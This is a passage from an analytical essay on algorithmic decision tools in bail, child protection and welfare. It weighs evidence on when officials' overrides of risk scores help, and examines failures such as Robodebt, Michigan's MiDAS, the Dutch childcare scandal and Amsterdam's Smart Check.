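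In the preliminary counts that Imai and colleagues published, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4 percent) without the score received a signature bond and had no new criminal activity on record, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1 percent) with the score. Needless cash bail must therefore have fallen by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by new criminal activity fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent of cases. Both differences are small, and in the updated data Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of error.

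The trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions, but the researchers could still compare the tool with the judge by looking at cases where they disagreed. When both favoured cash bail, they were either both right or both wrong. When the judge gave a signature bond and the tool recommended cash bail, the defendant's later behaviour showed which was right. The answer is unknown only when the judge set cash bail and the tool recommended a signature bond, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for the tool in those cases.

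Even with this uncertainty, following the tool every time would have produced substantially more needless cash bail than the judge did, and so would following a language model that the researchers also tried. The tool did not clearly make up for this by catching more people who went on to offend. When the researchers counted both kinds of error equally, the tool was significantly less accurate than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. For new crime of any kind, the result was unclear. The judge was clearly better only if needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. The tool was not clearly better at any weighting from 0.01 to 100.

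Some of the tool's harshness may have come from its cut-off rather than its predictions. The recommendation reflected the county's own policies as well as the PSA scores, so a different cut-off could have produced fewer recommendations of cash bail from the same scores. The study shows that the judge's decisions were better than the tool's recommendations, but not that the judge was better at ranking defendants by risk.

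### How well existing tools predict

The PSA's results elsewhere suggest that it ranks defendants by risk only moderately well. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) puts its AUC at about 0.64, the bottom of the 0.64 to 0.73 range in the review of six pretrial tools. Researchers cannot yet say with confidence which tool is the most reliable, or how any of them would perform in a new place.

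The same 2020 paper makes a harsher criticism of the PSA that rests on an invalid comparison. It claims that a rule of releasing everyone would easily beat the PSA because the rule would be right 85 percent of the time in Kentucky data. But the paper compares that accuracy with the PSA's AUC, which is a different measure. When most people attend court, any rule that flags nobody has high accuracy.

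The paper's more useful figure is that about three in four people who score 5 out of 6 for risk of missing court would return to court if released. A judge who jailed everyone with that score would needlessly jail about three people for each missed court date prevented. This estimate comes from defendants whom Kentucky's judges had released, so the risk may have been higher among those they jailed.

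The tools may also predict less accurately for some groups than for others. Most of the 11 studies in the review found similar accuracy across racial and ethnic groups, but three found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. The studies mainly checked whether people from different groups with the same prediction went on to offend equally often, and less often compared how many people in each group the tool had wrongly flagged.

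### Why the studies disagree

The New York and Wisconsin researchers tested different machines. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases and could combine facts in complicated ways. The PSA is a simple points scale, and its developers did not fit its weights to Dane County. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods as mixed, so some of the New York algorithm's advantage may have come from its local data rather than its complexity.

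The courts also differed. The New York simulation treated each decision as a choice between jail and release, and someone in jail cannot skip a hearing or commit a crime outside. Dane County's commissioners chose between accepting a promise to return to court and requiring a payment, and many people paid and went home. Better predictions can therefore prevent more missed hearings and crimes in the New York simulation than in Dane County. The judges may also have differed, so New York's results cannot show that Dane County's commissioners were equally poor at recognising risk.

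The simulation also assumed that officials would always follow the algorithm, whereas officials in the trial could ignore the PSA's advice. This difference explains why the PSA had little effect on decisions, but not why the tool alone would have done worse than the judge.

How the researchers measured performance can explain part of that. Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people in jail constant and counted missed court dates. Ben-Michael and colleagues left the tool's recommendations unchanged and counted both kinds of error. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool. In the invented example below, 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released.

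| Who decides | Jailed | Needlessly jailed | Released and missed court | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 200 | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Tool, jailing as many as the judge | 200 | 110 | 110 | 220 |
| Tool, with a lower cut-off | 400 | 270 | 70 | 340 |

When the tool is set to jail as many people as the judge does, it cuts missed court dates by 21 percent because it ranks defendants better. With the lower cut-off, it makes 60 more errors than the judge, but someone who thinks a missed court date is twice as bad as a needless stay in jail would still slightly prefer the tool. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases and the judge set it in 25 percent, so the comparison there was closer to the table's last row than to its middle row.

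A court considering deferring to a tool therefore needs to test it against its own judges, using the cut-off it plans to adopt. The New York result is good evidence that a strong algorithm can rank defendants better than busy judges do, but it isn't evidence for the PSA, which most American courts could adopt much more easily.

### The clearest cases

Both studies found that a machine was most useful for defendants at the extremes. In New York, Rambachan's safest policy was to let the algorithm decide only when the predicted risk was very low or very high. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge would have done well to follow the PSA only for defendants who had fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime, as well as the flag for violence. Showing the score only in the best-suited cases would have had a tiny benefit, reducing the judge's error rate by about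 one percentage point.

For high-risk defendants, a court could use a machine and still leave the decision to the judge. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a system that warns the judge when a defendant's risk is above a threshold the court has chosen. In New York, these warnings would have flagged the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, about half of whom the judges released. For low-risk defendants, a court could go further and let the machine release them automatically, as Kentucky does for some minor charges. Mistaken releases would at least show up as missed court dates.

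## Do officials improve decisions when they overrule the machine?

A reviewer can be quite good at spotting a machine's mistakes and still make the results worse. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer overrides it in 80 cases and is right in 30, whereas 80 overrides chosen at random would be right in only about eight. But the other 50 overrides turn correct decisions into errors, so total errors rise from 100 to 120.

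If every error is equally bad, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. When some errors are worse than others, let *a* be the harm of the error that an override would correct and *b* the harm of the error it would cause if the official is mistaken. Overriding then reduces harm when

share of overrides that are right > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

For the judge who thinks a release followed by an offence is four times as bad as needless jail, releasing a defendant when the machine recommends jail risks the worse mistake. To improve decisions, these overrides must be right more than 80 percent of the time. When the judge jails a defendant the machine would release, being right more than 20 percent of the time is enough. The judge still needs evidence for these overrides. If the court has already set the machine's cut-off to match the judge's values, the machine recommends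 release only when it estimates the risk at below 20 percent, so the judge needs a reason to think that this defendant's risk is higher.

A reviewer needs a stronger reason to overrule a more accurate machine. In the opening example, the machine is right nine times for every time it is wrong, so a warning sign makes an error more likely than not only if it is more than nine times as common among the machine's errors as among its correct decisions. The reviewer overrode 30 percent of the errors and 5.6 percent of the correct decisions, a ratio of 5.4, which falls short of nine. It would have been more than enough if the machine had been wrong in 300 cases, when the required ratio would have been only 2.3.

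### Judges compared at their own release rates

A bail judge may override an algorithm's recommendation because they disagree about how risky the defendant is, or because they want to release more or fewer people than the algorithm would. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023, later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*) separates these two reasons, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk score for missing court, another for a new arrest, and a recommendation they were free to ignore. They detained 12 percent of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released 54 percent of those it would have detained.

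The researchers compared a judge who released 80 percent of defendants with a rule that released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Matching the release rates also avoids the argument over how bad each kind of error is. With the same number of people released, releasing one more person who misbehaves means jailing one more person who would not have misbehaved, so both kinds of error rise or fall together.

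Because of the selective labels problem, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. As in the New York studies, they relied on a shift rota that assigned defendants to judges roughly at random. Among defendants below a given score, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate what that share would have been if everyone below the score had been released.

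On average, the judges' decisions raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with the algorithm. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent did no better than a rule that released the same share of defendants at random. An estimated 14.7 percent of defendants would have misbehaved if the court had released them all, yet 15.9 percent of those the judges released did so. The comparison with random release is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm, because the 70 percent figure has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

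Angelova and colleagues checked whether judges did worse than the algorithm because they were pursuing other aims. The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might have cared more about violent crime than missed hearings, or been reluctant to jail certain groups. The researchers repeated the analysis separately for missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests, and for defendants of different races, ages, education levels and charges. At least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group of defendants. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent did worse.

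The way this court worked may partly explain the result. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor, so they had little chance to learn anything that was not in the report. Dane County's commissioners, who had more information, did better relative to their tool, although that comparison used the tool's own cut-off rather than the commissioners' release rate.

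### What the better judges used

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. To explain the difference, the researchers built a separate model to imitate each group's decisions, using the same facts as the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs.

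The weaker judges therefore resemble Goldberg's clinicians, who were less accurate than equations modeled on their own judgments. In the lens model, the better judges had a positive *C* because their departures from their usual weights helped predict outcomes.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial means, none of which the algorithm considered, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. Court records also show that the weaker judges were less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although both facts were only weakly related to risk. They were more lenient than the better judges towards defendants with aggravating factors in the report, which did predict misconduct.

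A shocking case could also mislead judges. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial on another charge, the release rate for unrelated defendants over the next four shifts fell by 5.6 percentage points among the weaker judges and hardly changed among the better ones. Across all the judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. The drop was mainly among people the algorithm rated low-risk, and the defendants whom judges still released behaved no better than before.

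Prediction may not explain all of the better judges' success. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely than the others to order drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. The weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment or supervision prevented some misconduct, that accounts for part of the better judges' advantage, and a machine that only chose between jail and release could not have ordered either.

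### When the hotline's scores were wrong

Staff at a child-protection hotline often have more information than those judges had. In Allegheny County, they hear the caller's report and can look up the family's records. Since August 2016, they have also seen a model's risk score from 1 to 20. If the model scored any child's risk of being placed in foster care at 18 or higher, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

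For a time, a software fault made the tool read parts of some families' histories as zero, so it showed staff the wrong scores. Most were close to the correct score, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the rest. This suggests the families needed attention, although acceptance reflects another worker's opinion, not whether a child was harmed.

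Staff found it harder to overrule scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases marked as mandatory and 57 percent of those the tool had marked by mistake, though some of the mistakenly marked cases may have deserved a visit anyway. In a longer analysis with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that staff appropriately overrode most of the faulty recommendations but leaned slightly towards the tool's recommendation when closing a case required a supervisor's approval.

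These studies treat the corrected score as the right answer. They show that staff can catch a fault in the machine's data, but not that staff can improve on the machine when it works properly. The staff could still see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and an agency could easily take away both advantages. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started after the tool's introduction would have done as well.

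### Overrides and racial gaps

Hotline staff also overrode the Allegheny tool in ways that affected Black and white families differently. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every case the tool rated high-risk. After the county supplied better data, the *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the results. The table gives the corrected shares of children whose cases led to an investigation.

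| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff mostly prevented the tool from widening the racial gap in investigations. They did not make the gap much smaller than it had been before the tool arrived. Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of more families of both races, but that doesn't account for the wider gap. Black children would have been investigated 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times when staff used the tool.

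A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions, because it could result from staff missing some children in danger. The evidence on accuracy does not settle this. In the original data, the tool alone was correct for 51.0 percent of children and the staff for 46.5 percent, but in the corrected data, the staff were correct for 50.4 percent and the tool for 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a clear conclusion about which was more accurate.

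They also doubt that the comparison is fair to the staff, since it scores them on predicting foster placements and repeat calls, when they were trying to judge whether a child needed help now. A summary of the research by GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who looked at a family's criminal records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Ignoring the prison term may be sensible, or it may discard a fact that predicts harm. Nobody tested the worker's belief against what happened to such families.

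*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another child-protection agency that looked at harm to children more directly. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. In a random selection of the 4,681 cases, the team could look at a score for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The score came without an instruction, and the teams consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where they could.

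Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. They did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to search through a family's history and could concentrate on recent changes. Grimon and Mills think the workers may also have asked whether a visit would help, which the score did not measure. For example, another investigation may do little for a family with a long history, but may be worthwhile if a new partner has moved into the home.

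The trial provides strong evidence that the score helped staff, but weaker evidence that staff improved on it, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the tool decided alone. Grimon and Mills had to estimate how the tool would have performed alone, and concluded that staff using it probably did better. They concluded that staff probably also did better than they would have under a rule requiring teams to investigate every case above a certain score.

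### People and AI together in experiments

Laboratory studies can test a machine deciding alone, which courts and child-protection agencies usually don't allow. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in performance in standard deviations to allow comparison between tasks with different scoring systems.

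People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and by 0.27 in tasks that involved choosing between set options, as most official decisions do. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the shortfall largely reflects how people used that output.

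The average combines opposite results. People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One experiment produced both patterns, though the design and the AI's accuracy were the same.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
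| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the bird images, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100. On the hotel reviews, where guessing would be right about half the time, they introduced four more errors per 100 than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it cannot tell when its suggestions are good. This supports Green's objection to asking staff to catch the mistakes of a model that predicts better than they do.

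Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern with newer systems in *AutoAnalysis*, an October update that used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis doesn't show whether dividing the work caused the difference.

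Neither analysis is specifically about public officials. Many of the participants were students or people recruited online, who had no case file, no training and nothing at stake. When an experiment gives the person and the machine the same image, the person also has no information that the machine lacks, which is the best reason an official has for overriding a machine. The averages are a reason not to assume that a person and a machine together must beat either one alone, but an agency cannot use them to predict how its own staff would do.

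### Which overrides to trust

The most reliable overrides in these studies rested on facts that the machine lacked or had wrong, as when hotline staff could see a family history that the tool had read as zero. An official can usually write such a fact down, and a colleague can check it. But an extra fact helps only if it bears on the outcome, and officials often cannot know whether it does without seeing results from many similar cases. The bail algorithm did not include out-of-state addresses, for example, and judges who relied on them did worse.

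Bail judges see few of those results. In the mid-Atlantic city, slightly more than half of overrides sent the defendant to jail, so there was no outcome to check. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who went on to misbehave. If judges heard only about these failures, the feedback might affect them as the shocking cases did, so they would also need to hear about defendants with the same characteristics who did not misbehave. Even complete feedback may not be enough, since the judges in Goldberg's study learned immediately whether each diagnosis was right and were still less accurate than a simple equation.

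A court that wanted to leave overrides to its best judges could not identify them by their credentials. Years of experience, a law degree, time as a prosecutor and political affiliation did not predict who would beat the algorithm. Only a background in police work did, and former officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

Past results are more informative. When the estimated misconduct rate under a judge was one point higher than under the algorithm in the first half of the period, it was on average 0.69 points higher in the second half. But Angelova and colleagues warn that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on. The average judge in their data made about 110 overrides in three and a half years, and the outcome could be observed only for the roughly 50 that led to a release. With 50 cases, a judge whose overrides are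 right half the time could easily appear to be right anywhere from 36 to 64 percent of the time.

A court can learn faster whether a type of override works than whether a particular judge overrides well, because it can pool cases from all its judges. If overrides that cite a defendant's mental health turn out well across the court, the court could record mental health for every defendant and add it to the formula, as Angelova and colleagues propose. Weaker judges would then benefit from what the better ones had noticed, and the better ones would have one less reason to overrule the machine.

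## What went wrong in automated welfare systems

Welfare agencies have used automated systems to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people without lawful proof that they owed it. Critics often cite these scandals as arguments against deferring to machines, but the systems failed in different ways. Some judged cases badly. Others worked as intended, but their results could not justify the decisions agencies based on them. Several agencies also had no working way to find and correct mistakes. A more accurate model would have helped only with the first of these problems.

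### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. A Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the method. A computer compared the earnings each person had declared with the pay employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, DHS told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the computer spread the pay evenly over the employer's reported period, often the whole year. If the resulting average for a fortnight exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit, DHS raised a debt.

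Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly declares that she earns nothing while claiming.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

Averaging attributes A$1,000 of undeclared income to her for each fortnight she claimed, or A$13,000 in all. If, for illustration, her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, she would appear to owe A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, although she actually owes nothing. DHS also added a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435.

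A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and hid it during the half-year when he claimed benefits, would have the same annual total of A$26,000. No formula could use that total to distinguish between the two cases. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many claimants do not. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, gave the example in Austaxpolicy of students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

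DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the claimant and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to give more specific pay information. Robodebt made the claimant do this work instead. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notices a week.

Claimants often had no way to prove that they did not owe the money. DHS asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. Some letters went to old addresses, and DHS deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so DHS could have predicted that most people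 would have an averaged debt. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had one, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

Averaging income was also illegal, because under the Social Security Act a person's benefit depends on what they actually earn each fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act. The proposal Cabinet approved in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that DHS would not change how it assessed income.

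The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while that proposal was being prepared. It found that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred. Psychologists' explanations of why people trust machines too much do not account for this misconduct, because some officials knew about the legal problem and hid it.

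People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because tribunal members held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS disagreed with these rulings, so it should have referred them to the Department of Social Services, which could have appealed. Instead, it corrected the debts of the people who had won and went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing decisions that involve significant points of law or policy.

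The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

DHS had designed the scheme to need as few staff as possible. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people during the online phase. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries. Requiring an official to sign off each debt would not have been enough, because an official who checked only the arithmetic would have found it correct. The old compliance officers could catch mistakes because they had the power and the time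 to ask employers for better information.

DHS could also have tested averaging cheaply on a few hundred files its officers had already reviewed. It could have averaged the annual pay in each file and compared the results with the earnings employers had confirmed. According to the Commission, DHS instead launched the full online system without properly evaluating its pilot.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and impose penalties between October 2013 and August 2015. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes the financial pressure behind the system. The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. MiDAS wrongly flagged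 people for fraud, and officials made much the same mistake. People wrongly accused through MiDAS lost wages and tax refunds to the state, and some lost their homes.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The table shows the results from its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), with approximate numbers of reversals calculated from the published percentages.

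| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| **Total** | **62,784** | **70%** | **44,100** |

The 93 percent error rate that many accounts, including Carr's, give for MiDAS comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, not from all of the system's decisions. If all of those cases were among the 40,195 that the computer decided alone, the agency must have reversed about 75 percent of the rest.

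According to the agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. A mismatch between two records may reveal an overpayment, but it cannot show whether someone lied or misunderstood a form. The agency should therefore not have used the machine to make findings of fraud, even if it had detected every overpayment correctly.

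However, the agency was describing its own mistakes, and its account of the cases that investigators handled is doubtful. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72 percent of those reversals, the original finding relied on wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

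As in Robodebt, the error came from averaging income, but over a shorter period. Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other eight. His $6,500 averages $500 a week over the 13 weeks, so he appears to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaged earnings as evidence. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers did not, and in those cases nobody knows whether the claimant was overpaid.

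The agency did not choose at random which cases to send to an investigator, so the gap between 85 and 44 percent does not show that investigators halved the error rate. If the agency sent investigators the cases with stronger evidence or larger sums, those findings would have held up better whoever had made them. The table also leaves out findings that claimants had already appealed, and accusations that investigators dropped. Including the dropped accusations would make the investigators' record look better.

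The agency reversed more than four in ten of the fraud findings that investigators had handled, mainly because of averaged wages. Investigators who accepted averaged wages as proof could not correct a machine that relied on the same evidence, so better evidence would have helped more than keeping a person in the process did.

Appeals corrected few of the mistakes. They resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from this period, about 7 percent of the total. Thousands of people with good grounds to appeal did not, which is relevant to Aziz Huq's doubts about who appeals. In August 2015, the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. Its review led to more than $20.8 million in refunds, and in January 2024 a court also approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

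### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands used a real risk model, but the law and the officials who applied it ruined people who were only suspected of fraud. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and some fell into poverty. The cabinet resigned in 2021.

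The tax authority, which paid the benefit, used the model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score, so officials disproportionately examined foreign nationals. This was a fault in the model, and testing its errors by nationality could have revealed it.

The consequences of a check for a family depended on the law and on officials. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. For years, the tax authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had to return the whole benefit. A family that received €10,000 for a year but could prove it had paid only €900 of its €1,000 share would have owed the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

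Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. They refused repayment plans to many parents they considered deliberately or grossly at fault. These decisions did not depend on a risk score.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says an algorithm played "a leading role" in the scandal. That is a fair description of how some families came under suspicion, but the model did not wrongly flag all 35,000 accused parents. An unbiased model would have spread the checks more fairly, but the families it selected would still have faced the same demands. Under a proportionate law, biased checks would have done much less damage, though they would still have been discriminatory.

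### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to learn from these failures. Its caseworkers review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases.

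The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, age or nationality. The developers also chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score. Under the procedure in the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, one official would check whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another would carry out the investigation, and a third would decide on the benefit.

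A council of claimants and their advocates still objected. Only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so its members thought scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The city made some changes they had asked for, such as dropping age as a factor, but went ahead without their approval.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses data the city supplied to analyse the model. The table shows early test results per 1,000 applicants in each group.

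| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |

The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent more often, which looks like bias against them. But its flags were more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch, so by that measure it looks biased against Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because every wrong flag could expose an innocent person to an investigation. This was a reasonable value judgment, but it widened the gap between the groups in how likely a flag was to be wrong.

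To reduce the bias, the developers gave past cases more or less weight depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality, then retrained the model. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged Western and non-Western nationals about equally often. In internal tests, it was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. The gap between parents and other applicants, which the developers had not tried to correct, widened.

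The city then piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be correct. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. Nobody has fully explained the reversed bias. Chance may have contributed, since 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing errors between groups. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of everyone, a gap of 22 percent between men and women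 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

The comparison with caseworkers is also less certain than it appears, because published accounts differ. According to the investigation the Pulitzer Center published, a person reviewed each application alongside the model during the pilot. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two directly.

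Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that a pilot that showed enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify. Some team members had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Smart Check performed badly, or at least no better than the people it was meant to replace, but the city found out before using it widely. The city then went back to its caseworkers, who were not a fairer alternative. By the city's own analysis, they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a former data scientist on the project, said that returning to that process was itself a decision. The city could instead have kept testing the model without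 consequences for applicants, as it had before the pilot, and compared the model's errors with the caseworkers' on the same applications.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with little or no income. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains how the government screened applicants. Under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online. A computer searched their bank accounts and government databases for signs of income, and in many cases its decision was final. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

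Stricter rules would also have reduced the number, so that fall doesn't measure how many mistakes were made. But the bank check had a fault like the one in Robodebt. It could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant had received for someone else, because a bank record shows that money arrived but not why.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated checks. *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) reports the judge's view that the system was designed to exclude people. If the judge was right, better software would not have solved the main problem, because the system was doing what the government wanted. In Gaffley's view, the ruling does not ban automated decisions, which are not inherently unlawful, but the state must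 monitor them to make sure they respect the constitution.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners who brought the case argued that the databases wrongly excluded 33 percent of people and that officials rejected 99 percent of appeals. These figures are not findings of the court. A 99 percent rejection rate would be unremarkable if nearly all the original decisions were correct, but with an error rate anywhere near 33 percent, it would mean that the appeals were failing to correct mistakes. Appeals that only repeated the same bank check would produce that result.

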